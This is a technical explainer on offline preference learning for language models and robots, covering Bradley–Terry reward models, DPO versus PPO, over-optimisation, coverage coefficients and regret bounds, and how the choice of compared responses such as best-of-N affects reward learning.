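# Offline preference learning with imperfect reward models: which design choices matter

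## What offline preference learning is and where the reward model goes wrong

Offline preference learning trains a system, such as a language model or a robot arm controller, from a fixed collection of human comparisons. People see two outputs for the same input and mark the one they prefer, and the system is then trained to produce outputs of the preferred kind more often. Most recent work concerns language models, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011.

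Preference learning uses comparisons because a good reward function is often hard to write down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies this function, a formula that scores behaviour, and the system learns to score highly. Nobody has a good formula for a helpful answer or a considerate household robot, and a poor formula produces strange results, such as a game-playing agent that quits early to avoid negative points. Demonstrations are an alternative, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. However, a comparison carries little information, because it shows which answer is preferred but not by how much. Any dataset also covers only a minute share of the answers a model could give, and whatever the procedure infers about the rest may be wrong.

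### From comparisons to a policy

Offline preference learning trains a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. For a robot, the responses are actions and the prompts are states. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a language model already trained to imitate good written answers.

Offline preference learning starts with a preference dataset. The reference policy, or some other model, generates two responses to each prompt, and an annotator picks one. The dataset stores each comparison as a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of such feedback, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the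 annotator preferred that response. The label doesn't record the reason, which could be the correct name, the extra length or the cautious tone.

Next, a reward model turns the labels into scores. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and the chance of preferring one response depends only on the gap between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

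Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means choosing the function $r$ that makes the observed labels most probable, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

In practice $r$ is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding any amount $c(x)$ to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A reward of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the data don't put answers to different prompts on a common scale.

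Finally, an optimiser adjusts the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on it. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

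This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

Written in terms of $\pi_r$, the objective for each prompt is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ maximizes the objective.

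The exponential can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in probability. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with reference probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the rarer one scores a point higher. Its probability rises to 23% with $\beta = 1$ and to above 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. If that one-point gap is a mistake in the reward model, the smaller $\beta$ gives a bad answer almost all of the probability.

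For text, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is too many to compute. Practitioners therefore approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model minus the penalty, and shifts the policy slightly towards the higher-scoring ones.

### Training without a separate reward model

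Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the same solution and reads it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a comparison share a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry gap. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

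$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

Minimising the DPO loss is ordinary supervised learning on the stored pairs. The quantity $\beta\log \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ acts as an implicit reward, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every Bradley–Terry reward has this form up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. DPO therefore still fits a reward model, expressed through the policy, and is still affected by errors in the labels. With unlimited data on every response and a flexible enough policy, DPO and training against a separate reward model would in theory produce the same policy, but with finite data they may not.

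### Two meanings of "offline"

Researchers use the word "offline" in two ways, and the same algorithm can be offline in one paper and online in the next.

In the broad sense of "offline", only the human labels are fixed. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, define the offline setting as learning from a dataset collected beforehand, without further human contact, and use the terms "offline PPO" and "offline DPO". PPO generates thousands of new responses during training, but a reward model fitted to the old labels scores them. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, likewise count RLHF as offline when it has only a dataset collected in advance.

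In the narrow sense of "offline", training uses no new responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for DPO and its relatives, and calls PPO online even when its reward model comes from the same stored pairs. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) instead contrasts "offline" with a third label, "iterative", and counts PPO as iterative. Its main example of an iterative method is iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new responses, a fitted preference model labels them, and DPO trains on the result.

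| Method | New human labels? | New responses? | Broad sense | Narrow sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, or identity preference optimisation (IPO), on stored pairs | No | No | Offline | Offline |
| PPO against a reward model fitted once | No | Yes | Offline | Online |
| Iterative DPO, labelled by a model fitted to the stored pairs | No | Yes | Offline | Online |
| RLHF with fresh human labels each round | Yes | Yes | Online | Online |

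The distinction matters in practice. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, so measuring it requires fresh samples, as Song and colleagues stress. PPO generates these samples, but DPO uses only ratios on the stored pairs and doesn't measure how far the policy has moved elsewhere. Fresh samples are also easier to get in some settings than in others. A language model needs only some computing time to produce another response, whereas a robot has to move or a simulator has to run. The narrow sense is therefore the natural one in control, and it matches Chen and colleagues' general definition of offline reinforcement learning as learning from a static dataset with no further interaction with the environment.

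From here on, we use "offline" in the broad sense, which is better suited to comparing design choices because it lets us compare PPO and DPO on the same labels. We note when a method also uses no new responses.

### Where the errors come from

How much damage does a wrong reward do? Xiong and colleagues give an exact accounting. Write $r^*$ for the true reward, $\hat r$ for the learned one, $\hat\pi$ for the policy that is optimal under $\hat r$, and $J$ for true reward minus the KL penalty. For any comparison policy $\pi$, such as a good one that training ought to match,

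$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r^* - \hat r\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\hat r - r^*\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi).$$

The last term can only shrink the gap. The gap grows when the reward model scores the good policy's responses too low or the learned policy's responses too high. The second error is harder to control because $\hat\pi$ is chosen to score highly under $\hat r$, so it tends to produce responses that $\hat r$ overrates. An error on a response that neither policy would produce does not affect the gap.

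Scarce labels are the most obvious source of such errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, bound what $M$ comparisons can buy in a simplified model where the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_R$. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $K$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suits a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

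$$\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound holds for every training method, with or without a reward model. It rises slowly with more data because $M$ comparisons mention at most $2M$ responses and carry no information about the others, so no method can beat picking the best response among those mentioned. The best of $n$ normal draws grows only like $\sqrt{\log n}$. With $p = 1$ and a generous $K$, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the bound by about 21%. The independence assumption is severe, because the purpose of a reward model is to generalize from one response to similar ones. Even so, when Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger one, the predicted form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

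Labels can also be wrong or disagree. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, are noisy. That is high, given that random labels would be wrong 50% of the time, but the figure depends on what counts as noise, since two annotators who want different things from an answer can both be right. Disagreement of the kind the Bradley–Terry formula describes averages out as labels accumulate, but systematic errors don't, and more labels from the same annotators only strengthen the bias in the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists two such errors: annotators prefer longer answers because they look more helpful, and they prefer fluent answers even when those are false.

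More data cannot fix a reward model that is unable to represent the true preferences. A model that gives each response a single score cannot represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also applies one ranking to everyone, so if some readers want detail and others want brevity, the fitted scores reflect a compromise that may suit neither group. A small network may also lack the features needed to distinguish a correct proof from one that is plausible but wrong.

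The remaining source of error is distance from the training data. The labels describe responses from one policy, but optimisation produces another policy that responds differently. Tang and colleagues observed this in a controlled setting, where a large "golden" model stood in for human judgement and a smaller preference model learned from its labels. As the policy trained, the smaller model became less accurate on the policy's new responses. How fast such errors grow depends on coverage, which measures how well the data represent the responses a given policy would produce.

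These faults can make one another worse. If longer answers won more often in the comparisons, a reward model that scores length will predict held-out labels well, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) formalises this by splitting the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. Both parts appear in the exponential of the optimal policy, so optimisation amplifies both. In the paper's two-response example, the reward looks predictive in training, but the optimised policy produces fewer acceptable answers than before.

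That outcome is over-optimisation, in which true quality falls while the score under the learned reward keeps rising. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, the policy still resembles the source of the data, the learned and true rewards mostly agree, and both rise. Over-optimisation starts when the policy moves further from that source. Direct methods also over-optimise, although they have no separate score to monitor.

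Practitioners can address these errors at several points. Before collecting labels, they choose the source of the responses, which determines what the data will cover, and decide which pairs people should compare within a limited annotation budget. Once they have the labels, they decide how to fit the reward model and how to test it before optimising anything against it. They then decide whether to use its scores unchanged or lower them where the data leave them uncertain, how far the policy may move from the reference policy, and how to measure that distance. The choice between a separate reward model and direct training affects several of these decisions, and direct training also requires choosing a loss function and the baseline policy used in it. Robot control involves the same decisions but leaves less room for correction, because trying out a new action may mean running the machine.

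## How well the data cover the responses a policy might give

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those people compared, but training moves the policy towards other kinds. Coverage measures this mismatch. Theorists can use it to work out how much of a reward model's accuracy on the data carries over to a new policy, and how many comparisons a guarantee requires.

### The coverage coefficient

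Suppose the reference policy generated the compared responses. The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is the average, over its own responses, of how much more probable each response is under $\pi$ than under the reference:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A low value means good coverage. The minimum is 1, which only the reference policy attains. A policy that always gives the same response to a prompt has a coefficient equal to 1 divided by that response's reference probability. In the earlier example of two answers with reference probabilities of 90% and 10%, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the optimised policy's coefficient from 1.19 to about 10.

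*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that if another model wrote the compared responses, the coefficient's denominator should use that model's probabilities. The coefficient is infinite if the policy can give a response that the data source never produces.

A stricter version, $C_\infty(\pi)$, takes the largest ratio instead of the average. One rare response can make the two values very different. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million, and the policy raises it to one in a thousand without changing the relative probabilities of the other responses. The maximum ratio is 1,000, but $C(\pi)$ is only about 2, because the policy seldom gives that response.

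### Which policies the data must cover

All-policy coverage requires a bounded coefficient for every policy that the learner might output. If the policy is unrestricted, no useful bound exists for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token responses, so at least one has a reference probability below $10^{-469}$. A policy that always gave that response would have a coefficient above $10^{469}$.

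Local coverage, as Song and colleagues define it, requires a maximum ratio of at most $C_\kappa$ only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $\kappa$. The KL limit alone does not keep $C_\kappa$ small. They calculate that if a policy gives a response with probability $p$, the ratio can reach $e^{\kappa/p}$, which is about 22,000 when $\kappa = 1$ and $p = 0.1$.

Single-policy coverage requires a bounded coefficient only for the comparison policy, the good policy that training should match. It is the weakest of these conditions, and all-policy coverage is the strongest. Local coverage lies between them if the comparison policy is within the KL limit. If the comparison policy is outside that limit, local coverage guarantees nothing about it. Song and colleagues' theorems separating direct methods from reward-model methods depend on the difference between all-policy and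 local coverage.

### How reward errors carry over to a new policy

Xiong and colleagues' accounting traced the damage to two errors: underrating the comparison policy's responses and overrating the learned policy's. Write $V(\pi)$ for a policy's average true reward, without the KL penalty, and $e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$ for the reward model's error. Let $\pi^*$ be the comparison policy and $\hat\pi$ the learned one. The same accounting then bounds the regret:

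$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; -\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last term is the cost of holding the policy back, and it vanishes if training has no KL penalty.

The shift that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt cancels between the first two terms, so we can measure each error relative to a second response $b$ drawn from the reference policy. On pairs like those in the data, the mean squared error in the predicted reward gap is

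$$\eta^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x;\;a,b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(e(x,a)-e(x,b))^2\big].$$

Fitting the reward model makes $\eta$ small, but the regret depends on errors where $a$ comes from $\pi^*$ or $\hat\pi$. Reweighting the reference responses by their probability ratio connects the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\substack{a\sim\pi\\ b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\big|e(x,a)-e(x,b)\big| = \mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\,\big|e(x,a)-e(x,b)\big|\right] \le \sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\eta.$$

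The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the two root-mean-squares. The coefficient appears because averaging the squared ratio under the reference policy gives the same number as averaging the ratio itself under $\pi$. Applying this to both policies gives

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \Big(\sqrt{C(\pi^*)} + \sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}\Big)\,\eta \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

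*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to identify the cause of over-optimisation. The coefficient $C(\pi^*)$ is fixed once we choose the comparison policy $\pi^*$. But $C(\hat\pi)$ depends on the policy that training produces, and a learner that simply maximises the learned reward does nothing to keep it small. The only safe bound for such a learner uses the largest coefficient of any policy it could output, so the learner needs all-policy coverage.

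Huang and colleagues build a small problem in which this uncontrolled term causes the harm. It has one prompt and $n$ comparisons. The reference policy gives a decent response, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time and a worthless one almost half the time. Two other responses have a probability of $1/(2n)$ each. One is excellent, with a true reward of 1, and the other is worthless. The learner is given all this information except which rare response is excellent.

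There is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in any comparison. The learner then has no evidence for choosing between them, and if it picks the wrong one, its policy always gives a worthless response. With 1,000 comparisons, the mistaken reward model has a mean squared error $\eta^2$ of only 0.002, yet the policy does half a point worse than one that always gives the decent response. The data covered that safe policy well, with a coefficient of 2, whereas the learned policy has a coefficient of 2,000.

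The data were therefore good enough to support a better result. A method can avoid the mistake by being pessimistic about responses that are rare in the data, and Huang and colleagues prove that a chi-squared penalty removes the dependence on $C(\hat\pi)$.

### What poor coverage costs in comparisons

For a learner with such a guard, $C(\pi^*)$ sets the price. The squared error $\eta^2$ falls in proportion to $1/n$, so the regret falls like $\sqrt{C(\pi^*)/n}$. Bringing it down to $\varepsilon$ takes a number of comparisons proportional to

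$$n \sim \frac{C(\pi^*)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The omitted constant depends on how many reward functions the learner chooses among and grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, doubling a reward gap from 3 to 6 raises the win rate only from 95% to 99.8%, so labels carry little information about the size of a large gap.

Suppose a good policy always gives one particular response. If the reference probability of that response is 0.5, the coefficient is 2. If it is 0.001, the coefficient is 1,000, and the same guarantee takes 500 times as many comparisons. With the constant set to 1 and a target regret of 0.1, the guarantee takes 200 comparisons in the first case and 100,000 in the second. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound on the regret is about 22 times larger in the second case.

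A direct count supports this. Among 1,000 random pairs from the reference policy, about 500 compare the first response with a different one, and only about two compare the second with a different one. This ratio of 250 is as close to 500 as one can expect from a bound that ignores constants.

In the worst case, no method can avoid the regret that poor coverage causes. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that for any method there is a problem with a maximum ratio of $C$ on which the regret is of order $\sqrt{(C-1)/n}$ once $n$ is large. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a similar limit when the reward model is given and the method only has to choose a response. For any coefficient $C$ of 16 or more, some problem forces a regret of at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}$ times the reward model's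 root-mean-square error. Both results use problems built so that data on one response don't help to evaluate another.

The coverage coefficient can be much larger for long responses. If a policy makes every token of a 200-token response 10% more probable than the reference does, it makes the whole response $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million, times as probable. Zhan and colleagues prove that a coefficient of $C$ at each of $H$ steps can become $C^H$ for the whole sequence. They also show that good coverage at each step is not enough when people compare whole sequences, because in some problems the regret stays large no matter how many comparisons there are.

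Control problems are harder still because actions also change which states come next. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) studies offline learning from observed rewards, which is easier than learning from preferences. In its example, the data cover the optimal policy with a coefficient of at most 2, and the learner has only four candidate value functions, one of them correct. The number of samples the learner needs can still grow with the square root of the number of states. Single-policy coverage is therefore more useful for a language model, if we treat a whole response as a single action, than for a robot.

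### When responses share features

Probability ratios don't account for similarities between responses, but real reward models generalise across them. For example, after many comparisons in which the politer answer won, a model will rate a new polite answer highly. The simplest model of this is a linear reward, $r(x,y) = \theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of known features and $\theta$ holds their unknown weights. Every comparison then gives information about $\theta$, and so about the reward of every response.

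Feature-based coverage asks whether the compared pairs differed in the same features that the new policy changes. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $(\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b))(\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b))^\top$ over the compared pairs. For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues (2023), whose work Zhan and colleagues extend, measure coverage by

$$C_{\text{lin}}(\pi) = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}, \qquad v = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)\big].$$

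The vector $v$ is the change in average features from the reference policy to $\pi$. $C_{\text{lin}}$ is small if the compared pairs varied a lot in that direction and infinite if they never varied in it. $C_{\text{lin}}$ replaces $\sqrt{C(\pi)}$ in the error-transfer argument.

Zhan and colleagues' own measure also applies to nonlinear rewards. It is the largest ratio, over all reward functions the learner considers, of the error under the policy to the root-mean-square error on the data. For linear rewards, it is at most $C_{\text{lin}}$. The measure never exceeds the square root of the maximum probability ratio and can be far smaller. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) notes that coverage defined on reward functions neither implies local coverage nor follows from it, so feature-based coverage does not fit fully into the earlier ordering.

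Song and colleagues give an example with three responses and two features:

$$\phi(y_1) = (1,0), \qquad \phi(y_2) = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12), \qquad \phi(y_3) = (0,1).$$

The reference policy gives each response a third of the time, but the comparisons include only $y_1$ and $y_2$. Let the true weights be $(1, 10)$, so that the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (Song and colleagues print the weights in the opposite order, which would make $y_3$ the worst response, but their conclusion requires this order.)

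A policy that gives $y_3$ has no coverage when coverage is measured by probability ratios. But the features change by the same amount from $y_2$ to $y_3$ as from $y_1$ to $y_2$. The comparisons show that $y_2$ beats $y_1$ by 4.5 points, so the linear model predicts that $y_3$ beats $y_2$ by 4.5 points too. Any error in the first gap is repeated in the second. With $\beta = 1$, the optimised policy gives $y_3$ about 99% of the time, and $y_1$ and $y_2$, the two responses in the data, both become rarer. This result is correct, so a fall in the probability of the preferred responses does not necessarily mean that training has gone wrong.

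The same inference can fail badly when the true reward is not linear. Suppose the three responses are summaries of 50, 100 and 150 words, readers like the 100-word summary best, and the data compare only the first two. The longer summary wins those comparisons, so a reward that increases linearly with length fits the labels perfectly. A policy optimized for that reward then puts almost all its probability on the 150-word summary. Nothing in the data would reveal the mistake, and $C_{\text{lin}}$ would still indicate good coverage because it assumes the reward is linear.

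Song and colleagues also ran simulations with and without shared features. In the simulation with shared features, there were 100 responses with 16 features each, and 10,000 comparisons covered only half the responses. Both DPO and a method with a separate reward model raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In the simulation without shared features, there were 500 responses, and the comparisons again covered half of them. DPO still moved probability to the unseen responses, even though the data gave no information about which of them were good.

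### What can be measured in a real language model

Anyone with access to both models can compute the log ratio $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for any response, and averaging it over samples from the policy estimates the KL divergence. This takes no new labels, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out. The KL divergence also gives a lower limit on the coverage coefficient, because the average of a ratio is at least the exponential of its average logarithm:

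$$C(\pi) \ge e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

When Song and colleagues trained models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise posts, the KL divergence after DPO was about 45 for the smaller model and 69 for the larger. The second figure implies a coefficient of nearly $10^{30}$. Adding an explicit KL penalty on fresh samples reduced the smaller model's divergence to 27, which still implies a coefficient above 500 billion. With a coefficient that large, the ratio-based bound guarantees nothing unless the reward model's error on the data is below about one in a million.

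Yet these policies still had win rates between 42% and 51% with GPT-4 as the judge. This is probably because the reward generalises across similar responses, which makes feature-based coverage much better than the ratios indicate. Ratio-based theory is more useful for identifying possible failures and safer methods than for estimating how many labels a project needs.

Estimating $C(\pi)$ from samples is unreliable because very rare responses with very large ratios can dominate the average. In the one-in-a-million example above, 100 samples from the policy would miss the rare response 90% of the time and give an estimate of 1 instead of 2. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the share of a target distribution's responses whose ratio exceeds a threshold $N$. In the paper's graph-reasoning experiments, KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length,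 while this share did not. The paper uses the measure to study how well a model covers its training text in pre-training, but it suits any case where a few extreme ratios would dominate an average.

Other quantities cannot be estimated even with unlimited samples. If people or a closed model wrote the compared responses, nobody else has the probabilities needed for the denominator. Chen and colleagues note that neither KL divergence nor their own measure can then be estimated in general. The best policy's coefficient is also unknown, because finding that policy would require the true reward. This matters in practice because the ideal penalty strength in Huang and colleagues' method depends on that coefficient. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) notes that coverage assumptions usually involve such a comparison policy, and asks whether theory could avoid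 one.

Feature-based coverage is easier to approximate. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends ridge leverage scores, which measure how far a new input's features lie from the directions the data cover. For a language model, the natural features are the activations in the reward model's last layer. A high score is a sign that the reward model is extrapolating, but a low score is weaker evidence that it isn't, because, as Steier cautions, linear guarantees can give false confidence when the features come from an arbitrary deep network.

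## Choosing which responses to have compared

How well a dataset covers a good policy depends on which model writes the responses, how many are generated for each prompt, and which pairs annotators see. A team makes these choices before buying any labels. Responses are much cheaper than careful human comparisons, so a team can generate far more than it can afford to have compared.

The simplest option is to draw two responses from the reference policy and have an annotator compare them. The drawback is poor coverage, since the policy may rarely produce good responses. A stronger model or a human editor can supply good responses. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from one model, finds the best, and pairs it with one of the others. Experimental design starts from a large pool of responses and calculates which pairs would be most informative. A team can also collect labels in rounds, sampling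 each new batch of responses from the policy it trained on earlier labels.

### Quality of the preferred and rejected responses

Suppose the preferred responses to a prompt come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones come independently from $\pi_l$. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that the policy minimising the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

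This result doesn't require the Bradley–Terry assumption, but it does assume that the two responses in each pair are independent. That assumption fails when an annotator picks the winner of each pair, but holds fairly well when a strong model writes the preferred responses and a weak model writes the rejected ones. If the reference policy writes the rejected responses and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy is exactly $\pi_w$. DPO then imitates the preferred responses, so their quality limits the quality of the trained policy.

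In experiments by Pan and colleagues, better preferred responses consistently improved the trained policy when the rejected responses were held fixed. Changing the quality of the rejected responses while holding the preferred ones fixed made little difference. Raising the quality of both while keeping the gap between them constant also helped. A wide gap therefore seems to help mainly because it usually comes with a better preferred response.

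Rejected responses can still matter when one model writes both responses in a pair. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sorted each prompt's samples into seven positions by reward score and built 21 datasets from them. The choice of rejected response was critical, and the best position for it was two standard deviations below the mean. If rewards are normally distributed, that is roughly the worst of 25 to 30 samples, so the worst of several hundred would score too low. The method also depends on a strong reward model.

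*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether the gap between preferred and rejected responses should be large or small. It derives an ideal distribution for the rejected responses when the preferred ones come from the reference policy. If the target policy is optimal under the true reward $r^*$, this distribution is $\pi_l \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-r^*}$. Each one-point drop in reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely, relative to its reference probability, so the distribution favours worse responses only mildly and is far from always choosing the worst. It can't be computed exactly without the true reward, but it is a reason not to make the gap as wide as possible.

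None of this helps with good responses that are missing from the data. A training step can change the probability of such a response, because probabilities must sum to one and responses share parameters. Song and colleagues' simulations showed this, contrary to Pan and colleagues' claim that the probability stays the same. But unless the missing response shares features with those in the data, the data provide no basis for increasing its probability.

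### What best-of-N data teach a reward model

Training a separate reward model requires different data from training a policy that imitates. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two properties that govern how many comparisons it takes to learn a reward. The margin is the gap in reward between two responses. When it is wide, their ranking stays correct despite estimation errors that would reverse it if the margin were narrow. Connectivity is low when two reward functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still disagree on the pairs that matter later.

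Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out both properties for best-of-N data. Let $F(x,y)$ be the share of the base model's responses to prompt $x$ that are no better than $y$. Assume that the annotator always finds the best of the N, and that the rejected response is a fresh draw from the base model. The reward that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss is then

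$$r_N(x,y) = \log\frac{P_{\text{best-of-}N}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} + c(x) \;\approx\; (N-1)\log F(x,y) + c'(x),$$

where the approximation holds if each individual response is rare. The learned reward puts responses in the right order, but it depends only on their rank. If the base model's better answers are all nearly perfect, the learned reward still spreads them out.

Raising $N$ while keeping $\beta$ the same makes the next stage optimise harder. If the base model is also the reference policy, substituting $r_N$ into the formula for the optimal policy gives $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,F^{(N-1)/\beta}$, which is the distribution of the best of $1 + (N-1)/\beta$ samples. With $N = 4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy is equivalent to best-of-31 sampling.

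In practice, the rejected response is usually either a random pick from the same N samples or the worst of them. The preferred response is then always the better one, so the loss keeps falling as the reward gaps grow, and no finite solution exists unless the team limits the size of the rewards. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with such a limit, the learned gaps approach those of the independent version as N grows.

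A larger N widens the margins but removes comparisons between ordinary responses. The margins in the table below come from the approximate formula. The last column assumes the rejected response is picked at random, so both responses are below the median only if all N samples are.

| N | Margin between a median response and one at the 90th percentile | Pairs with both responses below the median |
|---|---|---|
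| 2 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 6% |
| 8 | 4.1 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 8.8 | 0.002% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a team should use a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In their synthetic experiment, $N = 2$ matched or beat larger values with 8,192 or more comparisons, and at 131,072 comparisons it was up to 10% more accurate than $N = 8$. They also trained reward models on responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using an existing reward model as the true reward. In that experiment, 2,048 comparisons with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with $N = 2$, though the $N = 2$ option needed half as many generated responses. Small N never overtook large N here, possibly because the test pairs depended less on connectivity.

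The saving in labels is smaller than it looks if people have to find the best response by comparing pairs. The paper gives the number of comparisons as $\log_2 N$, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes $N-1$ comparisons in total. For $N = 16$, an annotator would make 15 judgements to produce one training pair. The recommendation makes more sense when someone can pick the best at a glance, as with a grid of images.

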